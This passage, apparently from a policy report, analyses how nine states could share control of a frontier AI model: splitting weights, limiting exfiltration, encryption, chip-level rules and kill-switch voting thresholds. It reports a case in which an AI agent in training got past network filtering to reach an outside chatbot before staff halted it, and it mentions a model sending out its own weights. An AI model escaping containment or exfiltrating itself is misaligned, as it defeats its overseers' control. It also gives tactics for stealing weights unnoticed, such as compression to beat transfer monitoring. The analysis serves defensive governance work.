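Parties can also refresh their shares of a model's weights in multi-party computation. The parties that hold [1, 5] and [1, −2] can agree on the random numbers [7, −3]. One adds them and the other subtracts them, which gives [8, 2] and [−6, 1]. The new shares still add up to [2, 3], but the old [1, 5] and the new [−6, 1] add up to [−5, 6].

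In each case, a thief has to steal enough pieces within one period, as long as the honest holders delete the old ones. A spy who copied Japan's part of a split model in March and Germany's in June would have two parts that did not fit together. This is the main reason for the nine states to use the changing stages, even with fixed places.

The protection is weaker for a model than for a key. In a 2-of-3 scheme, one old key share and one new one reveal nothing about the secret. But in experiments by Long and colleagues, a full set of mismatched model parts still saved the attacker up to 40% of the training. Each model part is also valuable by itself, because its holder can study the layers in it.

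### Copies, refusals and vetoes

If each of the nine states holds a different part of the model and no other state has a copy, any one of them can stop the model by switching off its machines. A fire or a cut cable would also stop it. This 9-of-9 scheme has the same weakness that left IACR unable to complete its election, although a state that kept an offline backup of its part could at least recover from an accident.

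Long and colleagues keep several copies of each stage so that the model survives when participants drop out. Copying also removes each holder's veto. Suppose nine states are arranged in a circle, and each holds its own part of the model and the next state's. Two neighbours would then have to refuse together to stop the model, and as few as five states, rather than all nine, could assemble every part.

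The states could reproduce Forethought's 6-of-9 rule exactly with the padlock arrangement from Shamir's puzzle. They would divide the model into 126 parts, one for each possible group of five states, and give each part to the four states outside that group. Any five states would then lack one part, any six would have them all, and any four could stop the model by refusing to take part.

Each state would hold 56 of the 126 parts, or 44% of the model. Five colluding states would together be missing less than 1% of it. That is close to the case Martic and colleagues tested, a model with one layer missing, so the five could probably complete the model for 40% of the training cost or less. If they could afford that retraining, the other four states would lose their veto.

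Long and colleagues warn that a model nobody can extract is hard to inspect or disable, which could prevent safety evaluations. The nine states would need an agreement requiring every holder to let inspectors study its part, and to shut down all its copies when enough of the other holders ask.

### Combining splitting with enclaves

Splitting the model would help the nine states most if they added it to the protected hardware they would need anyway. If each country ran only its own part inside enclaves, a government that broke into its own machines would get a ninth of the model instead of all of it.

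Splitting the model would slow it down, but it would still run far faster than under encryption. Long and colleagues cite Petals, a system that splits unencrypted models among volunteers' computers, as reaching 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model. If each token had to visit nine countries and each hop took 0.075 seconds, travel would take about 0.7 seconds per token, or three and a half minutes for a 300-token reply. The data centres could work on other requests in the meantime.

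That delay would annoy people who use the model as a chatbot, but it would matter much less for research tasks that run for hours in parallel. The states could reserve the split arrangement for their most dangerous model and run weaker ones whole. A host that opened its servers would have only one part of the dangerous model, and would have to persuade the holders of the other eight parts to share them, steal those parts, or retrain replacements.

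## Planning for copies: theft, imitation and replacement

Any of these arrangements could fail and leave someone with an unauthorised copy. If someone steals a signing key, its owner can replace it. ICANN is now replacing the root key, although nobody is known to have stolen it. The nine states would have no equivalent remedy for a stolen model. A rival could also imitate their model without stealing it, and an encrypted copy that is useless today might be readable in a few years.

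### Replacing the root key

Resolvers, the programs that check DNSSEC signatures for internet users, each keep a list of the root keys they trust. To replace the root key, ICANN has to get that list changed on a huge number of machines it doesn't own. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) notes that it had done this only once before, in 2018.

ICANN generated the new key at a ceremony in April 2024. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the rest of the timetable:

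- 11 January 2025: ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone beside the old one.
- 10 February 2025: resolvers that update themselves begin to trust the new key.
- 11 October 2026: the new key takes over the signing.
- 11 January 2027: ICANN revokes the old key.
- 22 March 2027: ICANN removes the old key from the root zone.

When a resolver finds a new key in the root zone signed with the old key, it waits 30 days and adds the new key to its list of trusted keys if it is still in the zone. The wait defends against theft, because someone who had stolen the old key could use it to sign a key of their own, but would have to keep feeding that key to the resolver for a month without anyone noticing. To revoke the old key, ICANN publishes it once more with a marker that causes resolvers to remove it from their lists.

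The October switch went ahead on the planned day. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's German newsletter *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two examples. A mail administrator reported that servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed e-mail, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its software contained only the old key. Resolvers could use a saved copy of the old list for up to two days, so some failures would have appeared late, but ICANN made its announcement after that period.

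ICANN and Verisign postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because many resolvers seemed not to have the new key. This time, Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the new key well before the switch.

A theft would leave ICANN less time to prepare. Switching keys early would cut off every network whose resolver did not yet trust the new key, but the stolen key would keep working until ICANN switched. ICANN plans to publish each future key about two years before it is due to replace the current one, so that most resolvers will already trust a spare.

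About 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still had the 2010 root key in July 2026, more than seven years after ICANN revoked it. A thief with that key might be able to deceive these resolvers by intercepting their traffic. Resolvers without the old key would reject the thief's signatures, so ICANN does not need to find a stolen copy or prove that it has destroyed its own.

### A stolen model needs nobody's approval

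If one of the nine states copies the decrypted weights in March and the other eight find out in April, they can encrypt the original again with a new key and hand out new shares. This makes a second theft harder, but the stolen copy still works as well as before, because processors run any weights loaded onto them.

The states could make some uses of the model depend on a valid signature. If the official servers signed every reply, a ministry could reject instructions from a stolen copy that posed as the official model, and the states could revoke the signing key of any server they no longer trusted. This would prevent impersonation, but it would not stop a thief from using the model to find software flaws or help design a weapon, because neither use requires a valid signature.

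Tying the weights to particular chips gives the owners a little more protection. A copy of the encrypted file is useless on other machines, and the owners can make it unusable everywhere by destroying the chips that hold the keys. But once someone has extracted the plaintext weights, they can run them on any suitable hardware. Expiring permissions have the same limit, since a thief would use a machine that doesn't check for them.

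Stolen models also go out of date. If the project replaced its model every year, a copy taken in 2027 would be three generations behind by 2030, though the thief could keep training it. Falling behind would matter a great deal to a government that stole the model to get ahead of the others, but much less to a group that wanted one dangerous skill, because the copy would be as good at that skill in 2030 as in 2027.

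Another option is to give each data centre a slightly different version of the weights, with changes too small to affect the model's answers. If a stolen copy turned up, the states could tell which site it came from. This might deter a host government from stealing the weights, though a thief with two versions could compare them and obscure the differences.

The eight states might instead persuade the thief to delete its copy, but they would have trouble confirming the deletion. A government can prove that it has a file by answering questions that require the file, but there is no similar test to prove that it doesn't have one.

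Inspectors can check that a single drive holds no copy of the model by filling the entire drive with fresh random data and then reading it all back. If the data are correct, and the drive could not have fetched them from somewhere else, it has no room left for the model. Finding every drive is harder, because a one-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized device that a government could hide anywhere in the country. The other states could look at records and question staff, but they would be wise to plan as if a copy had survived.

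### The advantage of bulk

Models are so much larger than signing keys that their owners have time to catch a thief, while key owners do not. If a secure data centre can send out only one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| What the thief copies | At 100 kilobytes per second | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
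| One-terabyte model | 116 days | 11.6 days | 13 minutes |
| The same model compressed to a quarter | 29 days | 2.9 days | 3.3 minutes |
| Kimi K3, at roughly 1.4 terabytes | 162 days | 16 days | 19 minutes |

Compressing the model shortens the transfer in proportion, but it can raise the thief's chance of going unnoticed by much more. If the defenders had a 30% chance each day of noticing an unusual transfer, the thief would have less than a 2% chance of getting the full model out unnoticed, but about a 36% chance with the compressed one. Thieves can also compress more aggressively than the owners would, because they can accept a damaged model and repair it later with further training.

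RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs reach them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The company called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty extracting the weights before being detected.

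Text takes up so little space that a low limit need not interfere with ordinary use. At about four bytes per token, one megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens a second. A very busy data centre might need more. If it sent out 2 million tokens a second, its replies would total eight megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief who disguised the weights as replies could copy the whole model in about 35 hours.

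The states could check for pieces of the model disguised as replies by repeating a random sample of the calculations, as EigenAI's verifiers do when someone disputes a reply. A server that sent out such pieces would fail the check. If the thief could still hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic, the transfer would take nearly five months.

Traffic limits work best against remote hackers and against a model that tries to send out its own weights. They don't stop an employee from carrying out a drive. A host government could also replace the network equipment that enforces the limit, unless the other states had sealed it and posted guards. To move a new model to data centres in other countries while keeping the network connection slow, the owners could send encrypted drives by courier.

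### Learning from the answers

A rival may be able to imitate a model by training on its outputs, without obtaining the weights, whereas collecting even a million signatures made with a signing key does not help anyone forge a new one.

A model's answers reveal something about the model. The tiny model in the previous section had two weights, [2, 3]. Someone who didn't know them could copy the model exactly from two answers, by entering (1, 0) to get 2 and (0, 1) to get 3.

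Large language models are far too complicated for that, but a rival can collect many questions and answers and train its own model to answer in the same way. This is called distillation, and it produces a different set of weights with some of the original's abilities. The rival still needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data does little to prevent imitation, because a model's replies take up so little space. A million replies of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes, less than half of one percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. Sending them under a limit of one megabyte per second would take about 67 minutes, and nobody would have reason to stop them, because the model is meant to produce replies.

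In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3 (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

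Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both accounts may be biased, since a US official has a motive to stress copying and people close to the Chinese companies have a motive to play it down. Neither account is based on a reported measurement, so they support the conclusion that distillation helps but not an estimate of how much.

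Even the more modest view is a problem for the nine states, because each of them would use the model. The 6-of-9 rule would prevent the US from decrypting the weights on its own, but American officials could still collect the model's answers and train an American model on them. The other states could not revoke that model, just as they could not revoke a stolen one.

The states could cap the number of replies each government receives, keep a record of all requests and release the model's conclusions without its intermediate reasoning. The cap would have to be strict to matter. A government with 10,000 officials using the model would receive a million replies once each official had received 100, which might take a few weeks of normal work. For the most dangerous model, the states could restrict use to jobs they had all agreed on and share only the results.

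### Encrypted copies that someone opens later

If encrypted weights are stolen, they stay protected only until someone breaks the encryption. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason, according to the NSA text quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can.

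Replacing a signing key can make later forgeries useless, but replacing an encryption key does not protect copies that have already been stolen. If someone in 2032 uses the public half of the root key that ICANN retired in October 2026 to work out the private half, they will be able to forge signatures, but up-to-date resolvers will reject them. If someone copies an encrypted model in 2027 and learns its key in 2032, they will be able to decrypt the weights, however often the owners have changed the key since, because the stolen copy is still encrypted with the 2027 key.

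A thief can attack the fast cipher that encrypts the weights, such as AES, or the key wrapping, which is the public-key encryption that protects the cipher's short key on its way to an enclave. Key wrapping is more worrying because public-key methods rely on mathematical problems that someone may learn to solve.

The same weakness affects key shares on their way to the enclave. If six key services send their shares over encrypted connections, an eavesdropper can record all six messages. If the eavesdropper later broke the encryption, they would have a complete set. Refreshing the shares afterwards would not help, because the recorded shares all come from the same set.

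### What the factoring records mean

RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. AI helped to set new records for this in 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) records Eric Lu's announcement on 3 September that he had factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the factors of an 896-bit number, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

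Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 processors running at once. The record therefore came from better engineering and plenty of hardware, applied to an old method.

RSA keys in use today usually have at least 2,048 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers keys of this length still out of reach of ordinary computers. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder than the 896-bit record. At the same efficiency, that would take about a trillion GPU-years.

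Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor older 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Such keys are unsuitable for protecting weights that need to stay secret for years. The root key has 2,048 bits, as its 256-byte signatures show, and none of these results threatens it.

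That estimate of a million years assumes that nobody finds a fundamentally better method, and that assumption is less safe than it was a year ago. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use on the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details. But both companies know what the weaknesses are, and they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

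Outsiders can only guess which methods are affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Elliptic curves, like RSA, are a basis for public-key cryptography, but their keys are shorter. If he is right, threshold signing would be affected too, because FROST is often used with one of the curves he lists. An attacker who could work out the secret key from the public key would not need any keyholder's share.

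ICANN may also have to reconsider its plans. Domain Brief reported in October that ICANN intended to generate an elliptic-curve root key in 2027 and retire the RSA one in 2029. The plan predates the December warnings, and whether it still makes sense depends on which curve ICANN uses and what the two companies found. Either way, ICANN can choose another method and repeat the replacement process.

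### Protecting the weights for years

The nine states could not correct a mistake so easily, so they should start with the strongest wrapping available. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, is the obvious candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the family of mathematical problems behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest version of ML-KEM this way. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. However, CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack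 soon and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. The states could split the weights' key into two random-looking numbers, as in the scheme for a US veto, wrap one with ML-KEM and the other with an unrelated method, and send both. An eavesdropper would have to break both methods to learn anything about the key. The second method adds very little overhead, since only a few bytes need wrapping.

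CIRG also advises designing systems so that their operators can replace a broken method quickly. This would protect keys that the states sent after the replacement, but messages that someone had already recorded would be safe only if their key had never been sent over the network. Couriers could instead bring each data centre a secret key in a sealed bag, and the states could use it to encrypt later messages with an ordinary cipher such as AES, without public-key wrapping.

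How much effort to put into planning for copies depends on how long the weights stay dangerous. If a government wanted the model in order to take control soon after the project created AGI, a copy it could not open until ten years later would be of little use. A smaller group might still find the old model valuable, especially if it had become cheap to run by then.

The states should also be careful about who holds the encrypted file. If each stores a full copy, each lacks only the key, and any state that broke the wrapping once would have the model. Erasure coding, discussed earlier as a way to save storage, is therefore safer. A state that held one of nine pieces and later learned the key could read at most about a sixth of the weights, and would need pieces from five other states to get the rest.

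## Sharing control of chips and data centres that must keep running

Someone who has stolen or imitated a model still needs computers to run it, and nobody can copy those. A government that wanted another 100,000 accelerators would have to buy, house and power them, which takes time and is hard to hide. Sharing control of compute is difficult for two reasons other than copying.

Each data centre is in some country's territory, so the host government can always reach the machines before its partners can. Computing time also can't be stored. ICANN can sign next quarter's keys in advance, but a data centre can't process next month's requests before they arrive, so its services stop as soon as it loses permission to run. If an hour on one accelerator were worth $3, leaving 100,000 of them idle for a day would waste $7.2 million.

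Forethought's nine states would need a shutdown mechanism that an ordinary dispute or network fault would not trigger. It would also have to work when the host government wanted to keep the machines running.

### Rules inside the chip

One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would build the control into the accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two components. A guarantee processor, a small separate computer, checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from anyone who tries to open or rewire them. One possible rule would cap the computation in a training run, which the guarantee processors on many accelerators would count jointly.

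In the most robust version, data entering and leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which could replace the accelerator's network card. The processor then doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's reports about itself, and it can hold data back if the work breaks a rule. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so blocking that exchange can stop the training.

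If the states only want truthful reports about past work, the enclosure just has to show inspectors that someone has opened it. If they want a binding promise about future work, it must permanently disable the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules or extract the keys. The nine states would need an enclosure that disables the accelerator, because a host that seizes a data centre openly will not be deterred by leaving evidence.

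Self-disabling enclosures would make false alarms expensive. If 0.1% of the enclosures went off by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would permanently lose 100 a year.

### How far the hardware has come

FlexHEG was a research proposal when Petrie and Aarne published it in April 2025. They mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside, but they list the enclosure, the guarantee processor and automatic rule checking as future projects. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

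By their own estimates, hardware built into the chips could not meet that date. Adding it to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started work in April 2025, the changeover would end between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. If it started in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

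Two other routes are faster but less secure. Engineers could attach guarantee processors to existing accelerators, though an attacker might detach these more easily. Manufacturers could also change the firmware, the built-in code that controls a chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest new firmware might make existing accelerators stop unless they regularly received authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would rely on whatever physical protection the accelerators already had.

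Server accelerators in 2026 have some useful features, such as attestation and a protected mode. But standard servers still have nothing that disables the chip when someone opens the machine. The nine states could therefore start requiring signed permissions from a cooperative operator, but they could not yet enforce this requirement against a determined host.

### Changing the rules

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), looks at who would control the rules. It treats a new rule as a firmware update. During assembly, the manufacturer loads the guarantee processor with the public keys of several approvers, probably major states or blocs. The processor accepts an update only if all of them have signed it.

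Each update carries an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, and a clock in the device enforces it. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. If an update expires before the owner installs another, the device locks down or returns to stricter baseline rules. Without an expiry date, an owner who had found a useful flaw could decline the update that fixed it.

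Requiring every signature protects each state from the others. Under a 6-of-9 rule, six states could approve an update that slowed a type of chip used mainly by the other three. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. But a veto also lets the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are, because no new restriction can pass without its signature. Negotiations also take longer, and AI might change a lot in the meantime.

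### When the states cannot agree

Suppose nine approvers sign rules lasting until the end of March, and one of them, a state, refuses to sign the next update unless it gets a larger share of the project's profits. Without its signature, every chip would lock on 1 April. The others would probably give in before then, so the state could profit from the threat without carrying it out.

Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, wait for everyone else's machines to lock, and keep using its own.

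One proposal would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules when all of them cannot agree on new ones. A low threshold for extensions makes it hard for a few approvers to stop the chips by refusing to sign, but it allows another kind of cheating. For example, all nine states could sign stricter rules in March while one also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and installs it in a hidden data centre. The chips there would accept the extension because its signature is valid and they could not detect that newer rules existed.

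| Signatures needed to extend | States needed to prolong the old rules in secret | States needed to make every chip lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

A simple majority would be a poor choice for Forethought's founding states, because the five members of the Five Eyes alliance could do either of these things on their own. A threshold of six would stop them from extending the rules without a sixth state. It would also let any four states lock the chips, just as any four could refuse to unlock the weights.

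Other safeguards could make secret extensions riskier. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running and block any return to an older version. But a dishonest state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and so could not report. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. If a state's public signatures jumped from number 40 to number 42, the other states would ask to see number 41. The details of such a system are still a research question.

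### The case for a veto

Some people might welcome a system that any major state could halt, because they think advanced AI could affect everyone and so nobody should develop it without the consent of all the main parties. Aarne and Petrie find this most workable if designers can separate research from everyday use. Research chips would lock when the rules expired, while chips that ran finished models would fall back on baseline rules that barred their use for research.

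The argument is strongest if stopping is safe. Pausing a training run delays it, but the machines can resume from their last saved copy. But if the nine states stopped while a rival outside the project kept going, they could lose the lead that was supposed to let them proceed carefully. A state with a veto over every update could also block an urgent security fix or a new safety rule.

Baseline rules would make a deadlock less harmful. They could permanently allow any work on small groups of accelerators, as well as certain approved work, such as running models already found to be safe. A hospital could keep using its model while governments argued about the next training run, and a government that threatened to let the rules expire would have less leverage. Aarne and Petrie compare these protections to a bill of rights, but expect them to be very hard to build into early versions.

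The states could also try to limit what future updates may contain. One option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Designers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would suit states that began with very strict rules after a serious accident and relaxed them as they learned more. But under a ratchet, the states could not respond to a new danger with a new restriction, or force owners to fix a flaw. A ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state would be more useful, but nobody has a definition precise enough for a chip to apply.

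### What a ceremony can protect

An approver's update key is an ordinary signing key, so most of ICANN's methods would work for it. Each state could keep its key in an HSM and use it at a recorded session, with witnesses from the other eight states. A three-month lifetime would mean four sessions a year, the same number ICANN holds.

The signing workload would not grow with the number of chips, because they could all accept the same update, so nine signatures a quarter could be enough for a million chips. Releasing the key to a model's weights takes much more work, because each server may need its own quorum when it starts.

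The states would have to avoid signing extensions far ahead. If they signed a year of extensions at one session, none of them could withdraw consent until the year was over. ICANN did sign far ahead during the pandemic, when it prepared nine months of root signatures.

Losing a key would be more serious than at ICANN. New rules need all nine signatures, so if one key were lost, the states could extend the old rules but never change them. Petrie and Aarne would allow updates to change the conditions for accepting later updates. The states could use this to register a spare key for each approver, but they would have to do so before any key was lost. They should also choose a post-quantum signature method, because the chips might carry the same public keys for years.

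People who check DNS signatures want the check to work because it protects them from forged answers, but the owner of an accelerator may want the chip's signature check to fail. If the owner can bypass the guarantee processor, the chip will run without a signature, however carefully the nine states guard their keys. Enforcement therefore depends on the enclosure rather than the signing ceremony.

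### How many states should be able to stop the machines

Rules that expire every three months are much too slow for an emergency, so the states would also need the kill switches that Forethought proposes. Even if all nine leaders have access to them, the states would still have to decide how many must agree before the machines stop.

Suppose that each state has a 2% chance per year of ordering a stop by mistake, independently of the others. If any state can act alone, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is

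1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6%

or about one year in six. If three must act together, the chance falls to about 0.06%, even if three mistakes at different times of the year count as simultaneous.

The higher threshold also makes the switch less useful in a real emergency. If only two states see the danger, a switch that needs three states to act leaves the machines running. The last column of the table assumes that each state has a 30% chance of recognising a danger in time, again independently of the others.

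| States needed to stop | Chance of a false stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 16.6% | 96% |
| 2 of 9 | 1.3% | 80% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.002% | 27% |

Requiring two states to agree to a stop, instead of one, prevents more than nine in ten false stops and still catches most dangers. Requiring a third prevents few additional false stops in absolute terms, but it lowers the chance of catching a danger by 27 percentage points.

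These figures assume that the states' judgements are independent, which is doubtful here. Five of the states share intelligence, and all nine might rely on the same monitoring software, so one false report could mislead several of them at once. If that happened in 1% of years, the three-state switch would misfire in about 1.06% of years, 17 times as often as in the table. The software could also miss a real danger, leaving all nine unaware of it. Separate monitoring teams would help with both problems.

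Apart from the risk of mistakes, a state could use a switch to extract concessions. If one state's order were enough to trigger it, a hacker would only need to break into the worst-protected of the nine governments.

The length of a pause matters as much as the threshold. Any state could be allowed to pause the machines for 24 hours, say once a year, with three states needed to prolong the pause. At the 2% error rate, false pauses would stop the machines for an average of 4.3 hours a year, or about 0.05% of the time. The machines should restart automatically after 24 hours unless three states objected. If restarting needed a new 6-of-9 vote, any four states with a reason to withhold consent could turn a single mistaken order into a long shutdown.

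The nine could also require the machines to have a licence to run. Aarne and Petrie describe an operating licence that any one of several major states could grant, so machines would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect owners from political abuse, but the US could license its own data centres indefinitely. A licence could restrain a host state only if the machines there needed permission from other states.

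### A stop system run by one company

OpenAI has built a halt system for its own research. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a gap in the network filtering that was supposed to keep it offline, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the company's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and that an employee acknowledged the alert within another three minutes. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

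OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central halt system for research. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system tracks every research job that runs a model, including those that generate outputs for training, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

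A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that the halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The machines check whether they still have permission to run, and they briefly store the last answer, which causes the 35-second delay. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output.

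Control Room therefore works much like a lease that lasts 35 seconds. This has an important advantage over a stop signal, because a machine that needs constant permission will stop if someone cuts its connection, while one that waits for a stop signal will keep running.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. In September the main delay was the two and a half hours between the alert and the stop, so a faster halt would have helped only if staff or software had ordered it sooner. Three governments would probably take longer to decide than one company's security team, which is another reason to let a single state order a short pause.

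Control Room belongs to the company whose models it stops. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety group can review OpenAI's decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For joint control, the nine states would need a way to give orders without going through the operator, verify that the machines had obeyed, and prevent the operator from removing the system or restarting the machines early.

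They could build this by running nine permission services instead of one. The machines' idle time would depend heavily on how many services must grant permission. Suppose each service is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the machines needed permission from all nine, they would be idle 8.6% of the time, or about a month a year. If they needed permission from any six, they would be idle for less than a minute a year.

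A 6-of-9 permission system is thus reliable, but it takes four refusals to stop the machines. A single state that wanted to pause them would have to send a separate stop order, which the host could try to block. Each service could prevent this by repeating the other states' stop orders in its signed permissions. To hide one state's order, the host would then have to block the services that repeated it, which would soon leave the machines without permissions.

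Ordinary engineering also makes large AI services hard to switch off. Experts cited by Stan point out that big models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure can bring them down, and that a company may not control all of those sites. The nine states would need a complete list of the machines running their model, because the model would remain available at any site the switch missed.

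### Permission to start

Starting a new training run is rarely as urgent as stopping a dangerous one, so the states can require more votes to start a run than to stop one. A 6-of-9 vote that took two weeks would add little time to a run that lasted several months. But a service that people already depend on could keep running unless enough states objected.

Approving a long training run at the start may not be enough, because the model can gain abilities or develop bad behaviour along the way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI wants to work towards making this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like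 those in other safety-critical industries.

The nine states could divide a long run into stages and require an updated document and a new vote before each stage. If a vote failed, the machines would save the model and switch to other approved work, so the project would lose less computing time than in a full shutdown.

### A host that cuts the power

Whatever threshold the nine states chose, each could shut down the machines on its own territory, because no signature scheme can force a government to supply electricity. The US has half of the data centres, so by shutting them down it could force the project to drop half of its work. If the other eight states shared the remaining half equally, each would control about 6%, and the project could easily absorb the loss of one of them.

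American law might formalise this power. A bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous AI system to slow down or shut down. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the shutdown switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Either bill would put the switch under American control, to complement other states' switches rather than replace them.

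Spreading the data centres among several states is the best protection against a host that cuts the power. The states could agree in advance which services would move elsewhere, and keep enough spare capacity for the most important ones. Until that capacity was needed, the spare machines could run research that can be interrupted.

### A host that disables the switch

A host that keeps the machines running against the others' wishes is a greater danger. If the switch were ordinary software, the host could take over the building, replace the software and restart the machines within hours or days. The other states could still switch off their own half of the compute, but that would only increase the American share of the compute still running.

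With flexHEG, the host would have to defeat the enclosures, which would take time if it required physical work on each accelerator. Suppose a team needs two hours to open an enclosure without setting off its defences. Two hundred teams working ten hours a day would free 1,000 accelerators daily and take 100 days to free 100,000. The other parties would have time to respond, and the host would lose an accelerator with each mistake. But physical attacks on enclaves have already shown that an owner can do a lot with inexpensive equipment, and a flaw in the firmware might let the host release all the accelerators at once.

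The other states might also distrust the hardware, since the leading accelerator companies are American. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. One bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have good reason to make them strong. In Forethought's project, Japan or Germany might build the enclosures for the American data centres. Doubling the parts might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, and a faulty processor from either side could lock the machine.

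Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model of two rivals to ask when breaking an agreement pays. They set the value of staying in it at 1. U is the value of winning an AI race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Both sides do better by staying if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, little better than even odds. The inputs are guesses, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what the US would do. It suggests that the other states should above all keep w low, by making sure they can respond before a host that breaks out gets far ahead.

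Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what each side is doing might be more stable than one that relies heavily on binding rules, provided that it can address the danger. With verification alone, if one side cheats, the other can redirect its own machines immediately. Under binding rules, a host that escapes them gains a larger advantage, because the rules still restrict its rivals' chips. But verification alone would not let the eight other states stop the American machines, and they would enter the resulting race with at most half the compute.

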